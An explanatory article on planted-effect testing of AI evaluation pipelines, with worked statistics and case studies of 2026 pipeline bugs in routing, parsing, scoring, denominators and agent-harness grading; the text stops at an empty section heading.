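# Testing AI Evaluation Pipelines on Synthetic Data with Planted Effects

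## What a planted-effect test is

An AI evaluation puts a set of questions or tasks to one or more language models and turns their answers into a finding, for instance that one model gives in to mistaken users more often than another. The *evaluation pipeline* is all the code between the list of questions and the reported finding. It builds prompts, sends them to the models, stores the responses, extracts answers from free text, marks them, counts them and computes statistics. A planted-effect test checks this code. The researcher replaces the models' responses with synthetic ones whose rates and differences are chosen in advance, runs the rest of the pipeline unchanged, and compares the reported finding with the planted one.

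The check is useful because a broken pipeline usually still produces a plausible number. Somebody will fix a script that crashes, but one that files a tenth of the answers under the wrong condition still prints a percentage and an interval that look normal. Nobody can look up the right value either, since the evaluation would be pointless if the true rate were already known. Nowak (2026) had the same problem in *AllotNet* with a model of how people ration humanitarian aid. Real judgements come with no answer key, so Nowak wrote one first and tested the model against it.

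### One answer on its way to a claim

An evaluation might test whether models endorse a user's mistaken belief. Each question or task is an *item*, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" The researcher can ask it in a neutral condition or in one where the user adds that they are fairly sure the answer is Sydney. Each combination of model and condition is a *cell* with its own endorsement rate.

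The first piece of code turns the item into a *prompt*, the complete text that the model receives. If the template drops the user's added line, the model answers a neutral question that is still labelled as containing the line. *Dispatch code* sends each item to the right model under the right condition, then passes each answer to the right parser and scorer. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, the runner caches every call on disk. On a re-run, it skips any job whose combination of respondent, condition, model, repeat and presentation mode is already stored. If the credentials for a model family are missing, it logs a warning and continues without that family. These features are sensible and save money, but a skip rule based on labels like these can also keep old answers after somebody rewords the prompt, and a warning in a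 log is easy to miss.

The *response* is free text, such as "Canberra, though many people guess Sydney." A *parser* extracts a codable answer from it. A parser that searches for "Sydney" would misread this response, and one that accepts only single-word answers would discard it. A coding error of the second kind in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) discarded valid simulated answers on four questions. A *scorer* then decides whether the extracted answer shows the behaviour under study. The scorer may be a one-line comparison with the correct city or a second language model acting as judge.

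*Aggregation* turns the scored answers into a rate for each cell and then into a difference between cells. This requires an *estimand*, the exact quantity that the evaluation is meant to estimate, including who or what is in the denominator. If 60 of 200 answers endorse the error and 20 are refusals, the rate is 30% of all answers, or 33% of the answers that took a position. Either is reasonable to measure, but the code and the write-up have to use the same one. The researcher then calculates the confidence interval and writes the *claim*, the sentence that readers will repeat.

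*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, has the same stages but is much more expensive to run. It contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were open when Epoch AI assembled it. Each item is a conjecture written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Dispatch starts an agent in a container without network access, with a shell, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. The response is a Lean proof, so there is little to parse, and the scorer is a proof checker that accepts a submission only if it proves the identical statement or its negation. The aggregate is the fraction of conjectures the model resolves, with error bars of one standard error either side. These bars give roughly a 68% interval, about half as wide as the more usual 95% one.

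### Intervals, null effects and clustering

Suppose 60 of 200 answers endorse the error when the user volunteers a wrong guess, and 40 of 200 do so in the neutral cell, with a separate set of questions in each cell. The difference is 10 percentage points. Another 400 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure, and a *confidence interval* is a range that allows for this variation. The standard formula gives a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 18.4 points. The 95% means that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true difference. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*. Code with a wrong formula can have a coverage of 80% while labeling every interval "95%".

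An effect is *null* when there is no true difference. Even a correct method returns an interval that excludes zero in about one in twenty null comparisons, by chance. So a single such false alarm is weak evidence of a bug, but thirty in a hundred null comparisons would be very strong evidence.

*Clustering* is dependence between items that share a source. If the 200 questions in each cell are really 40 questions in five wordings, and a model that errs on one wording errs on all five, then each cell holds only 40 independent pieces of information. The correct interval then runs from about −9 to +29 points. The rates haven't changed, but the interval now includes zero, so the finding is gone. Biologists face the same problem. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) analyses experiments in which hundreds of biological cells in one microscope field receive the same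 programme of light pulses. Because the experimenters assign light to fields rather than to individual cells, an analysis that counts every cell as a separate trial will overstate the precision of its results.

### Replacing the model with written answers

A *planted corpus* is a set of answers written or generated to a specification, so that the researcher knows the correct output of the pipeline before running it. For the example above, the corpus would contain 400 responses, of which exactly 60 in one cell and 40 in the other endorse the user's error. These shares, 30% and 20%, are the *planted rates*, and the 10-percentage-point difference between them is the *planted effect*. An *answer key* records which responses endorse the error. The researcher keeps it separate from the pipeline and uses it only to check the output.

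The pipeline's only correct result is now 30% and 20%, a difference of 10 points, and (if the answers are independent) an interval from 1.6 to 18.4. Because the counts are exact, sampling error can't explain a discrepancy, so if the pipeline prints 8 points, either the code or the key is wrong. A corpus should also contain *null cells*, parts where the author planted no effect, because code that always reports a difference would pass a test made only of differences.

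The test covers only the pipeline stages that come after the corpus enters. A *stub model*, a program that replaces the model and returns scripted answers, exercises every stage from the prompt onwards. Other designs start later. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) generates datasets with the column names and types of the real data, some with an effect and some under the null, and checks whether the analysis code recovers the injected effect. A finished dataset like this tests the statistics well but can't reveal errors in dispatch or parsing. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) covers even less. It uses a language model to damage reference texts to known degrees of severity, then checks whether a metric's scores track the severity. Nowak's corpus covers more than either. Nowak generated its 5.6 million synthetic sessions through the questionnaire's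 production code, and all sixteen pre-specified checks passed. Nowak also reports that two of the checks are weaker than their titles suggest and that the model has not yet been applied to real data.

A smoke test passes if the code runs to the end without crashing, but a planted-effect test also requires the final number to be right. *Plausible but Not Valid* includes an offline mock provider that lets a user smoke-test the whole pipeline without credentials. A stub like this is not enough on its own to make a planted-effect test.

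The corpus itself can be wrong. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of synthetic Turkish items for testing language-model judges in which a bug in the generation code had made every item invalid. After the fix, 98.8% were valid, and one judge's accuracy on a selection task rose from 0.61 to 1.00, though on a smaller sample. Larger samples and replication would not have exposed the bug, because every repetition used the same bad items. Planted answers can also end up among real ones. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports a proposed dry run that emitted synthetic token counts preset to the expected result, in a form that the analysis script would have processed as real data.

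### Synthetic benchmarks and power calculations

Some benchmarks also use planted patterns, so they are easy to confuse with planted-effect tests. *SleuthBench* (2026) injects patterns into tables, such as data-quality problems or particular relations between a feature and the outcome, and grades language models on finding them as a data analyst would. A planted-effect test checks the evaluation pipeline, using a stub in place of a model. If the stub is written to endorse the user's error 30% of the time, the test checks whether the pipeline reports 30%.

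Some work falls between the two. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives a model a known persona and checks whether an automated pipeline for comparing models rediscovers it. The pipeline found the persona in every run, and on average it did so from 65% of the contexts that had no direct bearing on the persona. This does test a pipeline on more natural text than a script provides. But the researcher knows only which persona was planted, not how often it should show up in the answers, and so cannot tell whether a rate the pipeline reports is correct or off by a third.

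A power calculation estimates how many items a study needs. With true rates of 30% and 20% and 200 independent answers per condition, a study will detect the difference a little under two-thirds of the time, and a researcher who finds that too low will plan for more. The calculation assumes that the code works, so its result is the same even if the pipeline swaps the labels of the two conditions. It also needs a realistic guess at the effect size, whereas a planted effect can be any size that makes errors easy to see.

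### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians call this exercise fake-data simulation. In *Fake-data simulation as a research tool*, Gelman (2009) advised a reader who was unsure about some bootstrap confidence intervals to run the entire procedure on a fake dataset with a known true answer. He wrote that the exercise "won't prove anything" but catches big problems, and that a researcher can take it further by looking for fake data that break the method. In a later post, *There is no golden path to discovery*, Gelman (2024) recommended doing this before collecting any data, by making a dummy dataset and running the preregistered analysis on it. This requires committing to hypothetical effect sizes, which he thinks any study plan should include anyway. A commenter on the post said this looked just like the test data that programmers write, with normal cases, edge cases and bad data. Programmers'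 test data are probably the closer comparison for evaluation pipelines.

Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, call the recovery of true values under ideal conditions "a minimum requirement of any inferential computation", and they list programming errors among the reasons a computation can fail it. Their example is a regression on 20 rats at four doses of a toxin. They take the fitted intercept and slope, 1.2 and 10.5, as the truth, simulate new deaths from them and refit the model. Both values fall well within the 90% intervals. When they repeat the simulation 100 times, the fit occasionally produces extreme estimates, in one case an average slope above 95,000. The simulated deaths in that case (0, 0, 3 and 5 out of five rats per dose) put no upper limit on the slope. The same model had fitted the real data and passed the first simulated test, so one successful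 recovery is weak evidence that the fit is reliable. Modellers call this kind of check *parameter recovery*. Simulation-based calibration is a related but more demanding check that draws the true values at random.

Laboratory scientists use a *positive control*, a sample in which the effect is certainly present, and a *negative control*, in which it is certainly absent. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues analyse, the positive controls are cells with a reporter that light is known to drive. Code evaluation can use the same kinds of control. The test harness in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) passes all 421 reference solutions and fails every negative control that its developers tried, including programs that return nothing and programs that forge the signal for a pass. Such controls show whether individual answers are marked correctly, but not whether the pipeline then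 counts the marks in the right cell of the results table and computes the right interval for the difference. A planted corpus applies the same idea to those later steps.

Planted-effect testing has no settled name in AI evaluation. Xu and colleagues call it "synthetic validation", and Nowak calls it "planted-truth validation". Others use "dry run" or "smoke test", often for a weaker test, and programmers would call the corpus a "fixture". Anyone searching for precedents has to try all of these terms.

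### What a faulty run costs

One reason to test first is that large evaluations are expensive. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two problems, and its run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with the same model, which brought the total above $220,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 agent runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. It estimates that a version with eight runs per cell, which a statistically credible result would require, would cost $320,000. Simpler evaluations cost less. One pass through the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, cost about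 $1,200 with GPT-5.5 at medium effort and $4,800 with Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort.

Falling prices have not solved this. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But evaluators who want to know about current models have to run frontier models, and the cost of running those rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period because they are larger and reason at greater length. The overall cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or went up.

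The money at risk depends on where the fault is. If the researcher has kept the raw responses, an error in parsing, scoring or statistics can be fixed by rerunning cheap code. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* corrected its coding error this way, by recomputing the predictions from stored responses. If the fault is in the prompt or in dispatch, the stored responses answer the wrong question and the researcher has to buy new ones. Even that may cost very little for a few thousand short multiple-choice answers, in which case the reason to run a planted-effect test is that a wrong result may look as good as a right one.

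## How pipeline errors have changed evaluation results

In 2026, several researchers published accounts of errors in evaluation code they had written or relied on. The accounts are detailed enough to show what the code did, how much the result changed, and whether a planted answer would have revealed the error.

### Routing: a vote in place of a choice

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods for maths problems with a plain baseline, which asks a small model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Each comparison used equal amounts of generated text. In one of the methods, *best-of-N*, the model writes eight solutions and then picks the one it rates most likely to be correct. Best-of-N differs from the baseline only in using the model's pick instead of a vote.

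The analysis code re-scored every stored record and chose the scoring rule based on the record's structure. If a record contained a list of solutions, the code took a majority vote over them. This is correct for multi-agent debate, another of the seven methods, in which copies of the model read each other's solutions and then vote. But a best-of-N record also contains a list of solutions, so the code took a majority vote over the eight candidates and discarded the model's pick.

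The table shows the effect in four settings, with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

| Setting | Baseline at equal cost | Best-of-N, scored as a vote | Best-of-N, scored by the model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.1% | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 54.8% | 58.0% | 46.7% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 88.9% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
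| 3B, MATH-500 | 66.1% | 69.3% | 52.0% |

With the bug, best-of-N appeared to match the baseline or beat it by up to 3.2 points, and the difference was never significant. With the correct rule, it was worse in all four settings, by 4.9 to 14.1 points, and significantly worse in three. In an appendix, Mirzaei puts the gap between the vote and the model's pick at 8 to 17 points, but the percentages in the results show a range from 5.3 points, for the 3B model on GSM8K, to 17.3.

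The wrong results did not look odd, and Mirzaei found the bug while calculating the accuracy of the model's picks for a separate analysis. The best-of-N figures in the main table matched the majority-vote figures to the decimal place in every setting, although there was no reason to expect them to.

Mirzaei had already tested the study's grader on synthetic responses containing the correct answer to each of the 1,819 items in the two benchmarks. Each response came in six cosmetic variants, and the grader marked every one correctly. Mirzaei concluded that any remaining failures came from the models. But the test fed the grader one response at a time, so it never reached the code that chooses an answer from a record of eight. A single planted record could have exposed the bug. Suppose five candidates answer 12, three answer 15, and the model picks one of the 15s. The correct output is 15, but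 the faulty code returns 12. A record with eight identical answers would not expose the bug, and neither would most real records in these four settings, because the model's pick agreed with the majority on 63% to 89% of questions.

### Routing: the wrong condition under the right label

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. One run was meant to produce answers preceded by visible reasoning, but the generation code turned reasoning off by default and nobody had overridden the setting. Four GPUs ran for four hours without a crash or warning, producing direct answers that the code saved under a filename indicating that the model had used reasoning.

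They caught this error before the numbers went into a table because they had regenerated a known result. In the earlier run, 24% of answers had lacked the final line the prompt asked for, but in the new run only 1.1% did. Rescoring the old responses gave 24.1%, so the difference had to come from the responses rather than the scorer. A stub that returns the same scripted answer to every prompt would have missed the error. To catch it, the stub's answer has to depend on whether the prompt has reasoning switched on.

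A stub cannot detect some routing errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, including one for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Gringras excluded the sycophancy results labelled Gemini 3 Pro because they had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stub that logs each request will show whether the researcher's code requests the wrong model, but the test will still pass if the provider substitutes one model for another, because the stub has taken the provider's place.

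A method can also fail to run even when its code is correct. In Reflexion, one of the methods that Mirzaei tested, the model judges its own answer and tries again only if it finds the answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged itself correct on all 150 questions in both benchmarks, so Mirzaei's Reflexion results measured only a single attempt. On GSM8K, that attempt scored 3.9 points above the baseline, while a version that Mirzaei forced to retry scored 5.0 points below it, though neither difference was significant. Mirzaei found the problem by logging how often the retry ran. A test with a scripted verdict of "incorrect" would have triggered the retry and shown that the code worked, but only a run with the real model could reveal that the model never gave that verdict.

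### Parsing: correct answers that the code could not read

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) scored models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source toolkit from the research group EleutherAI. One of the harness's metrics, Math Verify, checks whether a model's answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference. The reference solutions mark their final answers with the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. The harness stripped this command from the reference answer before passing the answer to a parser that relies on the command to find the expression. For a reference answer such as `\dfrac{9}{7}`, the parser returned nothing, so even a correct response scored zero.

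To test the scorer, Schaeffer and colleagues ran the benchmark's own reference solutions through it. The solutions should have scored 100% but scored about 70% until the bug was fixed, after which they scored 100%. The bug affected versions of the harness before 0.4.8 (August 2025), so earlier MATH scores computed with this metric may be too low, by an amount that depends on which problems each model solved.

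Running the reference solutions is equivalent to testing on a small planted corpus with one cell and a planted rate of 100%. It takes little effort and finds correct answers that the code rejects, but it would not find a scorer that accepts everything. Failing to count valid answers also shrinks differences between cells. If a parser lost 30% of the endorsing answers at random in the corpus from the previous section, the planted rates of 30% and 20% would be measured as 21% and 14%, and the 10-point effect as 7 points.

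Parsers can also fail on one language's conventions. Greek uses a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, the reverse of English. The extraction code that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used followed the English convention, so it read 114.200 (a hundred and fourteen thousand two hundred) as 114.2 and marked it wrong. It would also have turned 3,5 into 35, which could make a wrong answer count as correct. The effect was small, with five correct answers out of 1,100 marked wrong in one model's maths results, a loss of 0.45 points. They found the fault only when they re-read the code as a possible reward signal for training. Testing the code on two planted answers, 17.500 and 3,5, would have revealed the fault immediately, but a test set of English-style numbers would not have.

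The same study had a parsing bug that reversed a finding. A language model judged whether short Greek texts were grammatical. For one model family, the code that separated the reasoning from the answer left a stray marker at the start of otherwise correct answers, and the judge marked them wrong because of it. As a result, the fine-tuned model seemed less grammatical than the original. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fixed the code and had the answers judged again, the original model had 32 correct out of 57 and the fine-tuned one 40 out of 58. To expose this bug, a planted answer must be in the model family's raw output format, markers included, because a clean sentence given straight to the judge would bypass the faulty code.

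Another example is the coding error in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, which discarded valid answers on four questions. Testing the pipeline on a corpus with valid answers to every question, in every allowed form, would probably have revealed the error.

### Scoring: rules that misread a clear answer

A scorer can pick the wrong part of a readable response. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked models to end multiple-choice responses with the line "The answer is" and a letter, but their scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model answered B and then explained why A and C were wrong, the scorer recorded C.

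The scoring rule penalised models that explained their answers. On one set of questions, it produced a 29.8-point advantage for the fine-tuned model, about 18 standard errors from zero. The advantage disappeared once the scorer gave priority to the requested line. Testing the scorer only on one-line answers doesn't expose this fault, so the synthetic data needs a planted response that names the correct option before the others.

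An earlier version of Gringras's study used a list of typical refusal phrases to decide whether a model had refused a request, although the preregistration had specified a language model as judge. The two methods agreed only weakly over 11,622 responses (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Gringras recomputed five exploratory findings with the judge, four changed. One finding about the model DeepSeek V3.2 went from −14.2 points to +3.6. Another shrank from −28.6 points to zero, and an estimated rate of information leakage fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

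Planted answers could have revealed the phrase list's weakness. Examples include a refusal without any stock phrase ("I'd rather leave that one alone") and a helpful answer that begins "I'm sorry to hear that". But whoever writes the corpus has to think of such phrasings, and somebody who could list them all would have written a better phrase list. The judge's labels may also be wrong. A second language model agreed with them on 94.7% of 3,451 rows, which makes them more credible, but two models can make the same mistake.

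Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew a claim that training had damaged their models after finding that the result depended on how they asked the questions. All twelve fine-tuned models had done worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked 300 of the same questions again and requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. Testing with a planted answer would not have exposed this error, because the gap depended on how the real models wrote when they reasoned at length.

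### Denominators: which answers count

Gringras compares direct prompts with *scaffolds*, programs that wrap a model in further steps, and reports the results both with unparsed answers counted as unsafe and with them left out. With ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, Gemini 3 Pro's safety rate was 1.6 points lower than with direct prompts when unparsed answers counted as unsafe, and 0.6 points higher when they were left out. The code had failed to parse only 3.4% of the ReAct answers and 1.0% of the direct ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold that splits each question into sub-questions, the safety rate dropped by 14.7 points with unparsed answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 points without them.

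Planted answers can show whether the code keeps unreadable answers in the denominator or drops them, if those answers are unevenly distributed between the cells. Suppose 20 of the 140 non-endorsing answers in the 30% cell are unreadable, and none in the 20% cell are. Code that keeps them gives a difference of 10 percentage points, and code that drops them gives about 13. If both cells had the same number of unreadable answers, the two results would be harder to tell apart.

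A limit on response length can create the same problem. Mirzaei capped every response at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which cut off some long solutions before they reached a final answer, and the code scored these as wrong. Methods that draw several solutions and vote lost well under 1% of their answers this way, but some single-solution methods lost 10% or more. Mirzaei therefore repeated the analysis on the questions that every method had answered. For a 7B model on MATH-500, this left 109 of 150 questions, and best-of-N went from 2.4 points below the baseline (not significant) to 2.7 points above it (significant). Mirzaei reports both versions because the excluded questions are the longer and harder ones. A planted corpus can show which questions the code drops, but not which set of questions is the right one to report.

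In an earlier run, the server allowed 4,096 tokens per request. The prompt asking the model to pick among its eight solutions had to contain all eight, and the server rejected 151 of these prompts for being too long. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so the remaining records came from the easier ones. For the 1.5B model on MATH-500, a single attempt was correct on 67.9% of the 78 remaining questions, compared with 47.3% of all 150. The longest remaining best-of-N run had 3,997 tokens, which suggested that the length limit, rather than random failures, had removed the missing runs. Mirzaei raised the limit and reran the affected cells until every question had an answer.

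Short scripted answers would never have hit this limit, and replacing the server with a stub removes it. Planted data can still test the next step. Deleting the hard items from one cell should make the pipeline report the missing records instead of printing a rate for the rest.

Mirzaei's description of this episode gives the accuracy of best-of-N on all 150 questions as 58.0%, which is the majority-vote figure in the table above. This error seems to be left over from the routing bug. The corrected best-of-N figure is 46.7%.

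### Recorded status: success for work that nobody did

In agent evaluations, the scorer often checks what the agent did to its environment. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) audited an evaluation built on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. An episode succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the agent's replies contain the required strings.

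The benchmark's scoring function determines the correct state by resetting the database, running the reference solution in it and computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. It never restores the agent's version. Its verdict is still correct because it hashes the agent's version before the reset. The benchmark's own runner uses this verdict and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's harness scored each episode separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the harness was comparing that result with itself.

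The archive held 4,320 episodes from four agents on 30 retail tasks. Correcting the labels reduced the number of database passes from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on the required strings, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction changed 1,244 episodes from success to failure and none from failure to success.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
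| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | about 64% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The agents lost different numbers of points, from 24.0 to 33.6, which changed the comparisons between them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, but its lead of 0.3 points over Qwen3.7-Plus was well within the margin of error. After the correction it was third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6) and 7.6 behind Qwen3.8-Max (0.5 to 14.7). The 1.2-point difference between the two Qwen agents was also within the margin of error. Neither the recorded nor the corrected scores identified a single best agent, but the correction did change which agents were in the leading group. Losses also varied by task. The median task lost 19.1 points, and nine of the 30 lost more than 40.

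Chen couldn't rerun the episodes, because the provider offers neither fixed random seeds nor permanent model versions. But the archive contained every action the agents had taken, so Chen repeated them in a clean database and compared the final state with the reference. Two checks support the replay. All 33,402 tool outputs matched the archived ones character for character, and the replay gave the original labels to 137 episodes that had never passed through the faulty code because they ended at the step limit.

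Chen describes the fault as an integration failure. The benchmark leaves the database in an unsafe state and Chen's harness read the database a second time, but neither would have produced a wrong label alone. A planted-effect test that used the benchmark's own runner would have passed, so the scripted agent has to run through the harness that the real evaluation will use.

The script can be very simple. Chen built an episode in which the agent changes nothing and says goodbye, and the faulty harness graded it as a database pass. A scripted agent that solves every task would not have exposed the fault, because a correct harness would also have graded it as a pass.

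### Why the wrong numbers survived

The wrong values in these cases were all believable. Best-of-N performed about as well as a vote, some agents completed nearly all of their retail tasks, and fine-tuning seemed to slightly reduce a model's general ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that their mistaken claims matched their expectations and so survived review until somebody ran a control. Errors that produce surprising results are probably caught sooner, because researchers look for a bug when they don't believe a number.

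All of these cases come from researchers who found a fault in their own pipeline, or in a tool they used, and chose to publish it. They can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because they leave out faults that nobody noticed or that somebody fixed without mentioning, and there is no count of the evaluations that ran correctly. The sizes of the errors aren't typical either, since a 30-point error is easier to notice and more interesting to write about than the half-point error in the Greek numbers.

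## Choosing what to plant and writing the corpus

The easiest way to design a planted corpus is to work backwards from the sentence the researcher hopes to publish. The researcher writes that sentence, turns it into an estimand, sets a rate for every cell, decides which items get which answer, writes the replies, and stores the answer key where the pipeline can't read it.

The worked example is invented. Models A and B each answer 40 factual questions in five wordings, which makes 200 items. Each model answers every item twice, once when the question is asked neutrally and once after the user has stated a wrong opinion, so the corpus holds 800 replies. The behaviour under study is agreement with factual errors, and the intended finding is that Model A does this more often after the user has stated the error as an opinion, but Model B does not.

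### From a sentence to an estimand

"More often" could mean several things. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of how readily models give in to users. The follow rate is the share of replies that match whatever the user asserted, right or wrong. The cave rate counts only questions that the model had answered correctly before the user objected. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) narrows the denominator further, to multiple-choice questions that the model still answers correctly when the options are swapped. It counts a question as sycophantic if at least one wrong opinion changes the model's answer.

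The worked example uses a simpler estimand. For each model, it is the share of all 200 items on which the reply endorses the wrong answer after the user states an opinion, minus the same share in the neutral condition. Refusals count as not endorsing and stay in the denominator.

The researcher also has to decide whether the claim is about these 40 questions or about questions like them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and accuracy on similar questions generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the 40 questions are only a sample.

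Such decisions are easy to leave open in prose. *Simulating data to check or preregister code*, a tutorial from the Open Science Center at LMU Munich (LMU-OSC), gives the example of a protocol that promises a logistic regression "adjusting for confounders" without naming the confounders or how to code them. An analyst who makes a dataset with the expected variables has to settle this in code. Writing a planted corpus has the same effect on an evaluation, since nobody can fill in the key's entry for a refusal without deciding what a refusal counts as.

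The two prompts should differ only in what the sentence is about. Gupta and colleagues audited SycEval, a benchmark with more reported caving when the user objects before the model answers than after. At the two weaker of its four levels of objection, only the "before" prompt names a specific answer. They wrote an "after" prompt that also names one and found that naming an answer raised the follow rate by 14.1 to 49.5 points. When both prompts named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five model set-ups.

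Adding "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" to "What is the capital of Australia?" has the same flaw, because it supplies a wrong answer along with the opinion. Both prompts in the worked example therefore ask "Is the capital of Australia Canberra or Sydney?", and the second adds "I think it's Sydney." A planted corpus would never reveal this flaw, because whoever writes it sets how often the scripted model agrees with the user, regardless of the prompt.

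### A rate for every cell

The table gives the full specification. Each row in the upper half counts items, and each column there adds up to 200.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees in both conditions | 20 | 12 |
| Agrees only after the opinion | 50 | 12 |
| Agrees only when neutral | 20 | 12 |
| Agrees in neither | 110 | 164 |
| **Total, neutral** | 40 (20%) | 24 (12%) |
| **Total, after the opinion** | 70 (35%) | 24 (12%) |
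| **Planted effect** | 15 points | 0 points |

Model B is the null cell of the corpus only under the chosen estimand. A pipeline that computed a cave rate instead would report that Model A gave in on 50 of the 160 items where it had not endorsed the error when asked neutrally (31%), and Model B on 12 of 176 (7%). B changed its answer on 12 items in each direction, as a slightly inconsistent model might if asked everything twice. The cave rate counts only the changes toward the error and treats them all as giving in. A pipeline that reports 31% and 7% may therefore be doing correct arithmetic for a different estimand.

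The models need different agreement rates so that swapping their cells changes the results. If both models agreed with 20% of errors in the neutral condition, code that swapped their neutral replies would still print the right table. With 40 agreements for A and 24 for B, the swap inflates A's effect to 23 points and gives B an effect of −8. Code that pools the two models by mistake prints an effect of 7.5 points.

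B is a null, so its two cells must have equal rates. Its agreements fall on partly different items in the two conditions so that bugs that leave the rates unchanged can still be detected. If the code swaps B's conditions, or a cache returns B's neutral replies in both, the rates stay at 12%, but comparing the codes with the answer key item by item reveals 24 errors in each affected cell. If the same 24 items agreed in both conditions, that comparison would find no errors. The interval for B would also shrink to a single point, because the standard error of a paired difference depends on the items that change between conditions.

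### How large the planted effect should be

A 15-point effect is realistic for this behaviour. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer had large effects, and that moving SycEval's formatting instruction from the objection to the question lowered one model's caving by 5.1 points.

A large planted effect reveals counting errors at least as well as a realistic one. If a parser loses some of the agreements, for example, the loss is easier to see in a planted effect of 30 points than in one of three. Rates of 0% and 100% are a bad idea, though, because a scorer that gives every reply the same mark could pass.

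The size of the planted effect matters much more when the pipeline has to decide whether there is an effect at all. Even a huge planted effect can prove little, as a study of networks unrelated to AI shows. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (Shao, 2026) analysed which sights 17 tourists had visited in Kyoto, out of a list of 80. One statistic was the number of four-cycles, cases in which two tourists visited the same two sights. Shao compared such counts with those in randomised networks where every tourist and every sight kept the same number of visits, and expressed each difference from the randomised average as a z-score, which is measured in standard deviations.

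To test the pipeline, Shao planted a dense cluster of four-cycles in a synthetic network. That network scored 239.4, while a control network with the same numbers of visits but no cluster scored −0.8. A second implementation gave 239.0 and −0.9. The effects in the real data were much smaller. Four-cycles scored about +1.0, and a related pattern, in which three of the four possible visits took place, scored about −5.8.

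The synthetic test rules out some faults, such as a pipeline that misses clusters or reports them everywhere. But Shao's earlier code had an error in how it randomised networks, which moved the z-scores by up to 0.27. That shift would be too small to notice against a planted score of 239, where the two implementations already differed by 0.4. Changing only the random seed moved the score of −5.8 by 0.66. Shao describes the synthetic networks only as falsification tests of the pipeline.

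Planting effects of several sizes is more informative than planting just one. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether language models differ in how heavy the tails of their toxicity scores are. The paper's pipeline reports a difference between two models only if their 95% intervals don't overlap and the estimated difference exceeds 0.10. Zhou tested this rule on synthetic pairs with five sizes of true difference and six sample sizes, from 200 to 3,000 extreme scores per model, using 80 pairs for each combination.

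| True difference | How often the rule reported a difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | at most 4% |
| 0.05 | under 10% |
| 0.10 | levels off near 46% |
| 0.15 | 79% with 1,000 scores, 90% with 1,500 |
| 0.20 | 61% with 500 scores, 94% with 1,000 |

If Zhou had planted only the largest difference in the largest samples, the rule would have succeeded at least 96% of the time. The smaller differences show that it misses about half of the effects exactly at its threshold of 0.10, regardless of sample size, because about half of all estimates of a true 0.10 fall below 0.10. Zhou regards this as suitably cautious, but researchers who expect effects near the threshold need to know about it.

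The worked example has one effect and one null, which is enough to check counting and labels. If the pipeline also determines which results count as findings, the corpus should include a third model whose effect is close to the smallest one the researcher would report.

### Exact counts or random draws

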